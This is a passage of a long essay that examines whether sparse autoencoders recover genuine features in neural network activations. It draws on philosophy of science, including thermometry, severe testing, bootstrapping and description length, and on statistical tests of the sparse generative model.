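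He also describes a case in which the features look right but are wrong. Suppose a network represents coloured shapes using six atoms, one for each of three colours and one for each of three shapes. An SAE with enough units might instead learn nine atoms, one for each combination. If the six atoms are perpendicular and have unit length, and each is always active at strength 1, a red circle has a code with two entries of 1 and a sparsity penalty of 2λ. A single atom pointing halfway between red and circle rebuilds the same activation with one entry of √2 and a penalty of about 1.41λ. Both dictionaries have zero reconstruction error, so the nine atoms give a lower training loss. The SAE can therefore learn the wrong atoms even though the data are exact sparse mixtures of the six true ones, and the wrong atoms would still be easy to label, for example as "red circle".

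Another objection is that a network can have knowledge it doesn't represent explicitly, which Smith, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, calls tacit. The chess program AlphaZero may choose one move over another because it has searched the positions that could follow each, and the reason for the choice may not be stored anywhere in the system. But this example does not count against the sparse generative model, because the search repeatedly calls a network whose activations could still be sparse mixtures. It is better evidence that a complete list of features would not explain everything the system does.

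In a later review of the essay, Smith wrote that he should have called it "the strong feature hypothesis is wrong". His main reason was a regress. If a network recognises Arabic by activating an Arabic feature, we still need to know what makes that feature activate. This is a good objection to treating a list of features as a full explanation, but it isn't evidence against x = Az either. His worry that the field was "begging the question about how neural networks actually work" fits the strong feature hypothesis better than the narrower claim about activations.

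### Testing a thermometer without a thermometer

Scientists who made early thermometers also had to assume the law they wanted to test. To find out whether mercury expands evenly as it gets hotter, they needed to compare its volume with the true temperature, which they could learn only from a thermometer. The philosopher Hasok Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement ("nomic" means "to do with laws"). NYU's notes on his book *Inventing Temperature* give the general form. To measure a hidden quantity X through an observable quantity Y, we need a law X = f(Y), but to test the law we would already need to know X. In a neural network, the hidden quantities are the sources, the observable one is the activation, and the law is the sparse generative model.

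Makers marked 0 at the freezing point of water and 100 at its boiling point, so all thermometers gave the same reading at those two points. Between them, the reading depended heavily on the liquid inside. When a mercury thermometer read 50, one filled with alcohol read 44 and one filled with water read 26.

In 1772, Jean-André De Luc tried to settle the matter by mixing hot and cold water in known proportions and calculating what the temperature should be. Mercury came closest, reading 38.6 when the calculated temperature was 40, while alcohol read 33.7. But his calculation assumed that water needs the same amount of heat for every degree, which John Dalton and others disputed, so his test of one uncertain law relied on another.

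Henri Victor Regnault found a test that assumed much less. In the 1840s he asked only whether thermometers of the same type agreed with one another, since an object cannot have two temperatures at once. Mercury thermometers failed because their readings depended on the glass. When an air thermometer read 350 degrees, mercury read 360.5 in one kind of glass and 354 in another. Air thermometers filled to different densities agreed to within 0.3 degrees up to about 340 degrees. The test could rule out a type of thermometer, but it could not guarantee that only one type would pass, since two types might each be consistent and still disagree with each other. In the terms used for recovery methods, Regnault had tested statistical identifiability.

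Chang answers the wider problem with what he calls epistemic iteration, in which scientists start from an imperfect standard, use it to build a better one, and then use the new standard to correct the old. People first judged heat by touch. They then built simple instruments that roughly agreed with touch but were consistent enough to show where it misleads. NYU's notes on the later chapters describe a smaller example. Fahrenheit wanted to measure the temperature of a mixture of two fluids, but the mixing vessel's own temperature affected the result. Chang's remedy is to start with the vessel at a guessed temperature, take a reading, bring the vessel to that temperature and repeat the experiment.

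Suppose the correct temperature is 60 degrees and the vessel contributes a tenth of each reading. A vessel at 50 degrees gives a reading of 59. A vessel at 59 gives 59.9, and a vessel at 59.9 gives 59.99. The procedure uses its own output as its next starting point, but it still approaches the correct temperature because most of each reading comes from the fluids. If the whole reading came from the vessel, starting at 50 would give 50 every time.

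Another way to avoid circularity is to use an instrument that does not rely on the disputed law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* discusses the apparent circularity of using a mercury thermometer to test whether objects expand when heated, since the thermometer itself relies on mercury expanding. Researchers can check it against a thermometer that measures the pressure of a gas held at constant volume.

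Some correction of this kind has already happened in SAE research. Hindupur and colleagues designed SpaDE partly in response to reports that representations of the days of the week lie on circles. As with Fahrenheit's vessel, whether further corrections will approach the truth depends on how much of each result comes from the network rather than the method.

### Evidence that was bound to fit

Many philosophers of science have held that evidence used to construct a hypothesis cannot also support it, a requirement known as use-novelty. Worrall (2006), in *Theory-Confirmation and History*, illustrates its appeal with the claim that God created the world in 4004 BC with fossil-like patterns already in the rocks. Whatever patterns geologists find, a creationist can say that God put them there. The theory then fits the fossils perfectly, but only because the creationist used them to construct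 it.

Scientists also use data to complete theories in perfectly respectable ways. Worrall gives the example of measuring the wavelength of sodium light. When light passes through two narrow slits, it forms bright and dark bands on a screen. According to the wave theory, the wavelength is

λ = dX/√(X² + D²),

where d is the distance between the slits, D is the distance to the screen and X is the distance from the central bright band to the next. If the slits are 0.5 mm apart, the screen is 1 metre away and the bands are 1.18 mm apart, the wavelength is about 590 billionths of a metre. For anyone who already accepts the wave theory, this is excellent evidence about sodium light. But the value of X does not support the wave theory itself, because a different value would simply have given a different wavelength.

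Training an SAE resembles this measurement. The sparse generative model corresponds to the general theory, and training uses the activations to fill in the dictionary, as the experiment used the bands to fill in the wavelength. If the generative model is true, the activations may be strong evidence for one dictionary over another. But producing a dictionary does not support the generative model, because training would have produced one from other activations too.

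A completed theory can still gain support by predicting something that nobody used to complete it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* gives the example of a physicist who measures the wavelength with two slits, then uses it to predict the result of an experiment with one slit. A successful prediction supports both the wave theory and the measured wavelength. An SAE's accurate reconstruction of activations it was not trained on is a successful prediction of this kind, but a weak one, because any method that had learned the general shape of the data might do as well.

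For Worrall, it makes no difference whether the evidence came before or after the theory. This matters because defenders of SAEs can fairly say they predicted the results. *Toy Models of Superposition* gave reasons in 2022 to expect sparse directions, and SAEs found recognisable ones the following year. Smith counts this as a real success and says it explains much of the excitement about SAEs. But the prediction, though made in advance, is impressive only if it might have failed.

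In *Severe Tests and Novel Evidence* (Mayo, 1996), the philosopher Deborah Mayo says that a hypothesis has passed a severe test if it would probably have failed had it been false. In her view, using the same data to construct a hypothesis and to test it is a fault only when it makes the test less severe. For example, a teacher who calculates from her students' exam scores that their average is 1121 has used the scores to construct that claim, but they are also conclusive evidence for it.

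The usual argument for use-novelty is that a hypothesis built to fit the data will fit "no matter what". Mayo points out that this could mean either that it will fit whatever the data turn out to be or that it will fit whether or not it is true. The teacher's average will match the scores whatever they are, but it will not match them if it is false. An opinion poll is similar. If 45% of a sample approve of the president and the margin of error is 3 points, the pollster reports that between 42% and 48% of the public approve. The report always fits the sample, yet a good polling method is rarely wrong. Reporting majority approval regardless of the sample would be a bad method because it would often be wrong.

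The sceptic's argument contains the same ambiguity. An SAE returns sparse codes whatever activations it receives, but the argument also depends on the claim that researchers would get equally impressive results if the assumption were false. This is obviously true when the result is that a TopK SAE has at most 32 active features, because the researcher chose that number. It is less obvious for recognisable labels, low reconstruction error or predictable effects on the network's behaviour. The facts about training and labelling alone therefore do not show that researchers would probably report such features anyway. That is an empirical claim, and one way to test it is to train SAEs on networks with random weights.

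### Circular, undecided or false

Evidence can also fail to settle a question without being circular. In the example of the coloured shapes, the six true atoms and the nine combined ones both rebuild the data exactly, so the data can't distinguish them, a problem philosophers call underdetermination. The data still rule out many other possibilities, since no dictionary of three atoms could rebuild all nine combinations. Better data could also distinguish the six atoms from the nine. If the strengths of the colours and shapes varied separately, one atom for red circles could no longer rebuild every red circle, while the original six atoms still could.

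Citing TopK's 32 active features as evidence of sparsity is circular, and more data would not help. The disagreement between SpaDE and SAEs that look for directions is closer to underdetermination, because the two accounts make different claims about the activations and a suitable experiment could favour one of them. Labels given after training are harder to classify. They are circular evidence to the extent that people would have found a plausible label for almost any feature.

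A circular argument for the features also doesn't show that they are unreal. The pollster who always reports majority approval is correct whenever most people approve of the president. Likewise, a network's activations could be exact sparse mixtures, and an SAE could have found every true atom, even though the SAE's sparse output was not evidence of either.

Individual features could be real even if the general assumption were false. Smith rejects the strong feature hypothesis but accepts that researchers have found many directions with robust effects on a network's behavior. One of his examples is Golden Gate Claude, a version of Anthropic's model that kept mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge after the company strengthened a single feature. A direction can have that effect even if much of the rest of the activation is not a sparse mixture of features.

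## Two replies: the assumption can be tested, or it can be dropped

Defenders of the sparse generative model can answer the charge of circularity by looking for tests the model could fail. Or they can stop claiming that activations have true sources and defend the dictionary as a useful description. Only the first reply preserves the hope that the recovery theorems apply to networks.

### Using a theory to test itself

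Many scientific theories concern quantities that no instrument measures directly, so scientists can find their values only by using the theories' own laws. In *Theory and Evidence* (1980), the philosopher Clark Glymour argued that such theories can still be tested fairly, through a procedure he called bootstrapping. As Rosenkrantz explains in *Why Glymour Is a Bayesian*, Glymour allowed scientists to use a theory to derive an instance of a hypothesis from the evidence, even if the theory includes that hypothesis. But the derivation must not guarantee success "regardless of what the evidence might have been".

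The gas law PV = kT shows how this works. P is pressure, V is volume, T is temperature, and k is a constant that depends on how much gas there is. Suppose an experimenter measures a pressure of 100 kilopascals in 3 litres of gas at 300 kelvin. The law then gives k = 1. This doesn't yet test the law, because any other pressure would have given another value of k. The experimenter then heats the same gas to 360 kelvin and squeezes it into 2 litres. With k = 1, the law predicts a pressure of 180 kilopascals. A reading of 150 would count against the law, because k would have to have fallen to 0.83 even though no gas had escaped. The experimenter uses the law to find k and then uses k to test the law, but the law could still have failed the test.

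Gruenberg describes the general pattern in *Bootstrapping and the Problem of Testing Quantitative Theoretical Hypotheses*. A scientist computes a hidden quantity from one set of measurements, assumes it has the same value in another set, and derives a prediction involving only measurable quantities.

Rosenkrantz describes a hypothesis from astronomy that could be tested under one theory but not under its rival. Followers of both Ptolemy and Copernicus believed that planets farther from the centre of motion take longer to go round it. In the Copernican system, observations determine the relative sizes of the orbits. Venus gets farther from the Sun in the sky than Mercury does, so its orbit must be larger, and the hypothesis predicts that its period is longer. Observations of the planets' cycles confirmed this and could have shown the opposite. In the Ptolemaic system, observations did not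 determine the sizes of the orbits, so astronomers ordered the planets by assuming the hypothesis. The resulting order was bound to agree with it, just as the output of a TopK SAE is bound to be sparse.

A theory can pass a genuine test while its hidden quantities remain unknown. Van Fraassen, in *Theory Comparison and Relevant Evidence*, gives an example with three measurable quantities, A, B and C, and three hidden ones, x, u and z:

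A = x + u, B = u − z, C = x + z.

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives A − B = x + z, so the theory predicts that A − B = C. Measurements of A = 3, B = 4 and C = −1 pass this test, but would fail it if C were 1. The passing measurements fit both x = 10, u = −7, z = −11 and x = 0, u = 3, z = −1. Van Fraassen calls evidence "strongly relevant" only if it also determines every hidden quantity in the hypothesis. Likewise, a test could support the claim that activations are sparse mixtures without showing which atoms are correct.

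The example also shows why it can be a mistake to test assumptions one at a time. Without the first equation, the other two are compatible with any values of B and C. Similarly, any 1,000 independent directions can produce every activation in a 1,000-dimensional space, so the claim that activations are sums of atoms can be tested only together with limits on how many atoms there are and how many are active at once.

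### A test that a dictionary could fail

Fitting a dictionary has its own circularity, because finding the atoms requires the codes and finding the codes requires the atoms. Norton (2020), in *Circularity*, describes how John Dalton faced the same difficulty with chemical atoms. He needed the formula of water to work out the relative weights of hydrogen and oxygen atoms, but needed the weights to work out the formula. Water contains about 8 grams of oxygen for every gram of hydrogen. If its formula is HO, an oxygen atom weighs about 8 times as much as a hydrogen atom, and if it is H₂O, about 16 times as much. Dalton chose HO, and chemists took more than half a century to gather the facts that settled the formula.

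Norton argues that some circular dependencies produce contradictions, some leave the answer open, as Dalton's did, and some determine it completely. For example, if B = W and W = 1 − B, each quantity depends on the other, yet both must be ½. Hillar and Sommer prove that the circular dependency between atoms and codes can also have only one solution, provided that the data are sparse mixtures and the samples are varied enough. So the circularity in fitting is harmless if the model is true, but whether it is true must be tested separately.

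Testing whether the dictionary can reconstruct activations outside the training data meets Glymour's condition, because the dictionary could fail, but it is still a weak test. A better test would check something that training did not reward.

Smith's example of coloured shapes suggests one. There, six atoms for three colours and three shapes rebuild the data exactly, but so do nine atoms for the nine combinations. Suppose a researcher withholds every red circle, trains an SAE on the other eight combinations and freezes its atoms. If the SAE has learned the six separate atoms, it can rebuild a red circle perfectly by adding red to circle, although it has never met the two together. If it has learned one atom for each combination it saw, it has none for a red circle. The best it can do, without negative weights, is to mix the two other red shapes with the two other circles. The result contains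 two thirds of the right amount of red and of circle, plus a third of each of the two unwanted colours and two unwanted shapes. The squared error is

2 × (⅓)² + 4 × (⅓)² = ⅔,

which is a third of the red circle's squared length of 2.

With a language model, the researcher could withhold French questions while keeping French statements and English questions. If the atoms for French and for questions also rebuild French questions, with no more active atoms than usual, that supports the claims that features add and that the network reuses the same directions. It would be weaker evidence of sparsity, because principal component analysis, which describes data by the perpendicular directions along which they vary most, could also rebuild the red circle. It would generally need more than two components to do so, so the number of active atoms matters as much as the size of the error.

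A failure would be harder to interpret, because the withheld passages might contain concepts absent from the training text, or the SAE's encoder might have missed a good combination of atoms, as it does in Cui and colleagues' analysis. A slower search for the best combination would show whether the encoder had missed one. A control set of equally unfamiliar passages, without the withheld combination, would help rule out missing concepts as the cause.

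### Crediting the wrong hypothesis

Christensen (1983), in *Glymour on Evidential Relevance*, found that Glymour's condition lets evidence support unrelated claims. Suppose someone believes that all ravens are black and that everything is divine. Together, these beliefs imply that a raven is black if and only if it is divine. Someone who sees a black raven can therefore conclude that it is divine, which is an instance of the second belief. A white raven would have led to the opposite conclusion, so the "test" could have failed, but only because the belief about colour was false.

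The same mistake is easy to make with SAEs, where successful reconstruction is evidence only about the geometry of the activations. Suppose a team believes that activations are sparse mixtures and that the network uses each atom in its computations. These beliefs imply that the dictionary rebuilds new activations well if and only if the network uses its atoms, so successful reconstruction would seem to confirm that the network uses them.

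In *Revisions of Bootstrap Testing* (1983), Glymour conceded that Christensen's examples made his formal account untenable. He thought the fault lay in the details, since one extra rule excluded all the examples. Roughly, the rule forbids a linking claim that reduces to one with fewer terms when we assume the hypothesis under test. For example, if the hypothesis is that everything is divine, assuming it reduces "a raven is black if and only if it is divine" to "a raven is black", so the rule forbids the first claim.

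The rule also excludes good tests. Norton (2002), in *A Survey of Inductive Generalization*, gives the example of water, which expands when it freezes. In 1849 James Thomson showed on theoretical grounds that any substance that does this must also melt under pressure. Given his result, a sample of water that expands on freezing is excellent evidence that ice melts under pressure. Yet Glymour's rule forbids this argument because it has the same logical form as the one about divine ravens. Thermodynamics supports Thomson's link, whereas the only reason to link blackness with divinity is a prior belief in both claims.

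Christensen had already suggested that logical form alone cannot settle which evidence is relevant. His *The Irrelevance of Bootstrapping* (1990) showed that the revised rule also accepts bad tests. Suppose a man believes that all and only Zoroastrians will have eternal life, that anyone who wears a sudra is a Zoroastrian, and that all and only Zoroastrians pray to Ahura Mazda. Under the revised rule, seeing his neighbour pray to Ahura Mazda in a sudra confirms his belief about eternal life. But another man could claim the same support for his belief that everyone except Zoroastrians will have eternal life.

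Christensen's example suggests checking whether the evidence fits the opposite hypothesis equally well. Accurate reconstruction fits the claim that the network uses certain directions as well as it fits the claim that the network ignores them, so it supports neither. To connect reconstruction with use, a researcher would need separate evidence for that link, as Thomson had for his.

Rosenkrantz thinks probability handles these cases better. On his account, evidence e supports a hypothesis h, given a background theory T, if

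P(e | T) < P(e | h, T),

which means that adding the hypothesis makes the evidence more likely. The neighbour's prayers are no more likely if Zoroastrians have eternal life, so they do not support that belief. This is the same principle as in the sceptic's argument. Bootstrapping therefore answers the complaint that nobody may use the sparse generative model in testing it, but a defender still has to show that the successful result was unlikely without it.

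### What makes one explanation better than another

Another defence of the model is inference to the best explanation. If sparse mixing would explain the success of SAEs better than any other account, that is a reason to believe that the activations are sparse mixtures. For example, Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024) calculate in *Interpretability as Compression* that SAEs give compact descriptions of activations, and hypothesise that this is possible because the true features are themselves sparse.

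The strength of such an argument depends on the rival explanations. Norton discusses Newton's claim that the force that holds the Moon in orbit is the same gravity that makes apples fall. The Moon is about 60 Earth radii from the Earth's centre, so if gravity weakens with the square of the distance, it should be 60² = 3,600 times stronger at the Earth's surface than at the Moon. The Moon falls towards the Earth by about 15.093 Paris feet in a minute. At the surface it should fall the same distance in one second, because a second is a sixtieth of a minute and the distance fallen is proportional to the square of the time. Objects there actually fall 15.096 Paris feet in one second.

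The same figures fit a rival account, in which the force on the Moon is separate from gravity, 3,600 times weaker, and equally strong at every distance. Norton shows that this account passes the same bootstrap test. But its supporters would have to choose 3,600 to fit the measurements, and would have chosen another number if the measurements had been different. Newton got 3,600 from the distance to the Moon, so its close agreement with the measurements would be a remarkable coincidence if he were wrong.

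Rosenkrantz explains how probability penalises adjustable theories. An adjustable theory's score should be the average of how well all its versions fit, weighted by how plausible each was beforehand, because nobody knew in advance which version the data would favour. For example, Ptolemaic astronomy put the centre of Venus's small circle, or epicycle, somewhere on the line from the Earth through the Sun, while Copernicus in effect put it at the Sun. Rosenkrantz divides the possibilities along that line into three kinds, and telescopes later confirmed the kind Copernicus predicted. If Ptolemaic astronomers had no reason to prefer one kind, the observation favours Copernicus by three to one.

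A sparse dictionary with 65,536 atoms in 1,000 dimensions has about 65 million adjustable numbers, all fitted to the activations. Any argument that the sparse model explains the data best has to penalize it for that flexibility. It also has to compare the model with serious alternatives, such as models in which activations form clusters, lie on curved surfaces or have no structure beyond the correlations between their coordinates. Researchers should put as much effort into fitting these alternatives as they put into fitting the SAE. Even then, the comparison can only identify the best of the explanations they have tried.

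### Dictionaries as compressed descriptions

Counting bits penalizes a model for its complexity, and the resulting argument does not require true sources. Under the principle of minimum description length, the best model of some data is the one that allows the shortest complete message describing them. The message has to include the model itself, so a complicated model must shorten the rest of the message enough to offset the length of its own description.

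Ayonrinde and colleagues apply this idea to SAEs. A sender who wants to transmit a set of activations first sends a sparse code for each one, then sends the decoder, which the receiver uses to rebuild the activations to within an agreed tolerance. Sending a code with L active atoms out of D takes at most about

L(B + log₂ D)

bits, where B is the number of bits for each weight. Making the code sparser reduces L, but usually requires a larger dictionary, which raises D. Ayonrinde and colleagues also require that people can understand each feature separately, so that an explanation of several features is the sum of the explanations of each. They point out that this requirement concerns the decoder, whereas the claim that a network's true features add up concerns the network. They make no guarantee that an SAE's features are the "true" factors.

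They illustrate the argument with an SAE for GPT-2, an early language model whose activations have 768 entries. The SAE describes each activation with 65 of its 25,000 atoms, which takes 1,405 bits, including the bits for naming each atom and 7 bits for each weight. Sending all 768 entries at 7 bits each would take 5,376. At the other extreme, they say a dictionary with an atom for every possible 128-token text would take 13,993 bits, but their own formula gives 2,006. They mistakenly multiplied the 7 bits for the weight by the 1,999 bits for naming the atom instead of adding them.

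As they acknowledge, the comparison with 5,376 bits is also unfair because the SAE captures only 93% of the variance, while the direct code loses only rounding error. The natural remedy is to have the sender also transmit what the SAE misses, at the same precision as before.

Take activations with 1,000 dimensions and an SAE that uses 32 of 65,536 atoms for each. Choosing 32 atoms from 65,536 takes

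log₂ C(65,536, 32) ≈ 394 bits,

where C counts the possible sets. Ayonrinde and colleagues' formula would charge 512 bits, because it also pays for the order of the atoms, which the receiver doesn't need. Weights of 8 bits each add 256, for a total of 650. Now suppose the code removes 80% of the variance in every dimension. The remainder varies less than the original activation, so it takes fewer bits to send. For roughly Gaussian quantities, cutting the variance to a fifth saves ½ log₂ 5 ≈ 1.16 bits per dimension, or about 1,160 in all. The sparse code therefore gains about 510 bits per activation.

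The dictionary has to be sent as well. At 16 bits for each of its 65 million numbers, it takes about a billion bits. Spread over a billion activations, that adds only about one bit each, but spread over two million it would cancel the gain.

The GPT-2 example shows much less compression under the same accounting, because most of the apparent saving came from leaving out the error. If the SAE removed 93% of the variance in each of the 768 dimensions, sending the error would take about 1,473 fewer bits than sending the activations directly, but the sparse code would add 1,405. The complete message would be about 1% shorter than the activations, or about 7% shorter if it did not encode the order of the atoms. Real activations vary far more in some dimensions than in others, so the true figure could be quite different.

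### The rival that uses only correlations

Sending each coordinate separately is also a weak baseline, because it ignores correlations between coordinates. A better code uses the covariance matrix, which records how strongly each pair of coordinates varies together. The sender rotates the activations onto their principal components, which are uncorrelated, and uses fewer bits for the directions with little variance. This code needs no bits to identify atoms, and the matrix has only about 500,000 distinct numbers, so sending it adds little to the message length.

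How much this code saves depends on the data. The table assumes that each of the 1,000 original coordinates has a variance of 1. With mild correlations, half of the principal components have a variance of 1.8 and half have 0.2. With strong correlations, 200 have a variance of 4.2 and 800 have 0.2.

| Code | Extra bits sent per activation | Bits saved per activation | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse dictionary, 80% of variance removed | 650 | 1,160 | 510 |
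| Covariance, mild correlations | 0 | 370 | 370 |
| Covariance, strong correlations | 0 | 720 | 720 |

The dictionary does better in the mild case but worse in the strong one. A full comparison would also use any correlations left in the SAE's remainder, which could improve the SAE's result. Ayonrinde and colleagues do not report such a comparison for GPT-2, so their figures do not show whether the SAE found anything beyond correlations.

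If a sparse dictionary beat the covariance code by a wide margin on new activations, this would be good evidence that the data have structure that correlations don't capture, but it would not show that the structure was a sparse mixture. For example, if the activations formed 65,536 tight clusters, identifying a cluster would take only 16 bits, and a code that did so might beat both the dictionary and the covariance code.

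### When the shortest description is not the true one

Minimising the number of active atoms and minimising the length of the description can lead to different dictionaries. Ayonrinde and colleagues consider two features, A and B, each either on or off. An SAE could learn one atom for each feature, or three atoms, for A alone, B alone and both together. The three atoms always give a sparser code, because an input with both features activates one atom instead of two.

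Description length favours the three atoms only when A and B occur together often enough. If A and B are independent and each is on 10% of the time, two atoms need an average of 0.938 bits per input and three need 0.954, so two are slightly better. If A and B are on together 9% of the time and each is on alone 1% of the time, two atoms still need 0.938 bits but three need only 0.598.

So minimum description length can prevent some of the needless splitting that sparsity encourages. But in the correlated case, the data could come from exactly two atoms whose sources tend to occur together, and the shortest description would still use three. Which dictionary gives the shortest description also depends on which codes are allowed. Ayonrinde and colleagues show that if one feature implies another, as "bird" implies "animal", a code that specifies "bird" only after "animal" is always shorter than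 one with separate atoms for birds and other animals. Ordinary sparse training would never favour the shorter code, because it activates more atoms.

Their experiment on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, suggests that short descriptions can nevertheless be easy to understand. They trained SAEs of different widths and compared those with the same reconstruction error. The narrow ones learned small fragments of digits, and the widest learned atoms that looked like whole digits. The shortest description came from an SAE in between, whose atoms looked like pen strokes that several digits could share. People write digits with strokes, so the useful description here resembles the process that produced the data. This comparison is harder to make for the activations of a language model.

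### The price of giving up true sources

Treating a dictionary as a description avoids the circularity objection, because a description can be useful whether or not the sparse generative model is true. But the recovery theorems assume that model, so they can no longer be used to show that the dictionary's atoms match the true sources. Suppose a dictionary contains no atom for a network's recognition of dangerous requests. If the atoms were known to match the true sources, this would be a reason to think that the network has no such feature. But a dictionary that is only a convenient summary may lack the feature simply because leaving it out kept the summary short.

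No dictionary has to be best for every purpose, either. Ayonrinde and colleagues let the tolerance refer either to the error in the activations or to the change in the network's predictions when the rebuilt activations replace the originals. The two measures can rank dictionaries differently. For example, one dictionary might capture 95% of the variance but miss a faint direction that determines whether the network answers yes or no, while another captures 90% but includes that direction. The first would be better for storing activations and the second for studying the network's answers. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) states the practical question in its subtitle: "Which Readouts Survive Sparse Compression?", where a readout is something that a later step computes from an activation.

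Researchers who take this view still have to show that their dictionary is useful by comparing it with alternatives on the task they care about. Success would justify using the dictionary for that task, but not calling its atoms the network's own concepts. That is a claim about the network, and it needs a test that could show it to be false.

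## Whether the data themselves can refute the model

Anyone can compute the averages, spreads and tails of recorded activations without fitting a dictionary. If the activations are mixtures of independent or sparse sources, some of these statistics must be related in fixed ways. A researcher can check these relations without interpreting any features, and if they don't hold, the model is false.

### Two ways to fail in two dimensions

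Whitening data with two coordinates makes the coordinates uncorrelated and gives each a variance of one. Rotating the whitened data preserves both properties, so a test for independent sources has to use more than variances and correlations. Such tests usually use the fourth-order cumulants, which measure how far averages of fourth-order products depart from their values for Gaussian data. Two-dimensional data have five of these cumulants. Two are the excess kurtoses of the coordinates, and the other three are cross-cumulants, which come from the averages of x₁³x₂, x₁²x₂² and x₁x₂³. The second cross-cumulant, for example, is the average of x₁²x₂² minus 1.

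ICA has to fit all five fourth-order cumulants with three parameters, the angle of the sources and the excess kurtosis of each. The cross-cumulants of independent sources are zero, so if the model holds, some rotation of the axes must make all three cross-cumulants zero at once. The analyst can adjust only the angle to meet these three conditions, which leaves two restrictions that the data can violate.

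Both restrictions show up in a graph of excess kurtosis against direction. With independent sources, the excess kurtosis at an angle θ from the first source is

κ₁cos⁴θ + κ₂sin⁴θ = ⅜(κ₁ + κ₂) + ½(κ₁ − κ₂)cos 2θ + ⅛(κ₁ + κ₂)cos 4θ.

The right-hand side is a constant, plus a wave that repeats every half turn, plus a wave that repeats every quarter turn. Any whitened data give a graph of this form. If the sources are independent, the quarter-turn wave must be exactly a third as high as the constant, and if they are also heavy-tailed, each peak of the half-turn wave must coincide with a peak of the quarter-turn wave. The Laplace sources in the earlier table meet these conditions. Their graph has an average of 2.25 and a quarter-turn wave of height 0.75, so the graph ranges from 1.5 to 3.

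The number of restrictions grows quickly with the dimension. In 100 dimensions there are 4,421,275 distinct fourth-order cumulants, while ICA can adjust only 4,950 angles and 100 kurtoses to fit them.

### Heavy tails without sources

A simple example breaks the first restriction. Let g be a pair of independent standard Gaussian numbers, and multiply both by the same random factor:

x = √v · g,

where v is 0.5 or 1.5 with equal chance. The result is like hiss from two speakers that share a volume knob, which someone keeps switching between quiet and loud.

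The average of v is 1, so each coordinate still has a variance of 1. The average of v² is (0.25 + 2.25)/2 = 1.25. The fourth power of a standard Gaussian averages 3, so the fourth power of x₁ averages 3 × 1.25 = 3.75, and the excess kurtosis is 0.75. The average of x₁²x₂² is 1.25, so the cross-cumulant is 0.25. For either value of v, the distribution is the same in every direction, so the excess kurtosis is still 0.75 and the cross-cumulant still 0.25 after any rotation of the axes. Independent components would have a cross-cumulant of zero, so no rotation makes the components independent.

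The coordinates are uncorrelated, but a large value of x₁ suggests that the volume is high, which makes x₂ more likely to be far from zero too. An ICA algorithm would still return two axes for any sample of these data, and both outputs would have heavier tails than a Gaussian. Someone who took heavy tails as a sign of success would conclude that ICA had found two sources, but no linear unmixing of these data gives independent components.

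### More sources than dimensions

The volume example cannot come from two independent sources, but three can approximate it closely. If three atoms of length √⅔ ≈ 0.82 are set 120 degrees apart, and each source has a variance of 1 and an excess kurtosis of 1.5, the mixture has the same covariance and the same five fourth-order cumulants as the volume example. No finite number of independent sources reproduces the example exactly, but a researcher would need statistics beyond the fourth order to distinguish this mixture from the example.

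In higher dimensions, counting adjustable numbers shows roughly how many sources there must be before the model stops restricting the fourth-order cumulants. In 100 dimensions, each extra source adds 100 adjustable numbers, 99 for the direction of its atom and one for its contribution to the fourth-order cumulants. By this count, the restrictions disappear at about 44,000 sources, when there are as many adjustable numbers as cumulants.

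A model with fewer than 44,000 sources cannot fit every possible data set, and one with more may not either. Sparse sources have positive excess kurtosis, so data with negative excess kurtosis in any direction would refute a mixture of them, however many there were. Sixth-order and higher statistics add restrictions, but estimating them takes much more data.

The limit grows roughly with the cube of the dimension and is about 42 million sources in 1,000 dimensions. A model with 65,536 independent sources would have about 66 million adjustable numbers to match 42 billion fourth-order cumulants. The data could therefore easily refute independence at the sizes researchers commonly use for SAEs, and even for dictionaries too large for Wang and Seigal's uniqueness theorem to cover.

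Refuting independence does not refute sparsity. Suppose the data are exact sparse mixtures Az, and we multiply each data point by its own random positive factor √v. Since √v · Az = A(√v · z), the new data are sparse mixtures of the same atoms with just as many zeros, but the sources are no longer independent. Testing sparsity itself requires restrictions that follow from the zeros.

### Counting exact sparse codes

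Suppose a dictionary of m atoms reproduces N samples in d dimensions exactly, using k atoms for each. Only the direction of an atom matters, so the dictionary has m(d − 1) adjustable numbers. Each sample has to lie in a k-dimensional subspace spanned by some of the atoms, which imposes d − k conditions. Data with no special structure satisfy the conditions only if there are enough adjustable numbers to go round, which requires

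m ≥ N(d − k)/(d − 1).

When k = 1, this gives m ≥ N, so fitting structureless data exactly requires a separate atom for every sample. Fitting a million structureless activations in 1,000 dimensions, with 32 atoms for each, requires at least 968,969 atoms. A dictionary of 65,536 atoms could fit at most about 67,600 of them exactly. If it fitted a million real activations exactly, the sparse model would have passed a severe test in Mayo's sense, because structureless data would almost certainly have failed. Data with some other kinds of structure would also pass, such as data confined to a single 32-dimensional subspace, but a researcher could detect that separately.

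Allowing for error, as real dictionaries require, weakens the test a great deal. Information theory limits how well any code can describe Gaussian data. If 1,000 coordinates are independent and have equal variance, a code of R bits must leave at least a fraction

2^(−2R/1000)

of the variance. The sparse code in the earlier example, with 32 of 65,536 atoms and 8-bit weights, took 650 bits, so on such data it would have to leave at least 41%. If a dictionary removed 80% of the variance with this code, the data could not be structureless noise of this kind.

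The data could still be correlated noise. In the earlier Gaussian case, 200 directions have a variance of 4.2 and 800 have a variance of 0.2. The best possible 650-bit code could remove about 85% of the total variance, so a dictionary that removed 80% would no longer rule out such noise. This limit does not show that any sparse dictionary could do so well on correlated noise. That needs an experiment, because the count of atoms can no longer settle it.

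### The edges in photographs

Vision scientists have already had a similar dispute. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field trained a sparse coding model on small patches of natural photographs. Its atoms looked like short edges, each with its own position, orientation and width. Simple cells, a type of neuron in the primary visual cortex, respond to much the same patterns. ICA soon gave similar results, while methods that only remove correlations needed extra constraints to produce such edges, as Eichhorn, Sinz and Bethge (2009) recount in *Natural Image Coding in V1*. These findings seemed to suggest that photographs are mixtures of independent edges and that the brain had learned to unmix them.

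Roland Baddeley raised an early objection, also in 1996. Edge filters have heavy-tailed outputs on photographs, as the theory predicts, but so do filters with random weights that sum to zero. *Nonlinear Extraction of Independent Components of Natural Images Using Radial Gaussianization* (Lyu and Simoncelli, 2009) explains why this matters. If the patches were mixtures of many independent sources, a random filter would add up a little of each, and by the central limit theorem its output would look almost Gaussian. The volume example suggests that the heavy tails come from varying contrast instead. Contrast is low in a patch of clear sky and high in a patch of foliage, so it acts like v and gives every filter's output heavy tails.

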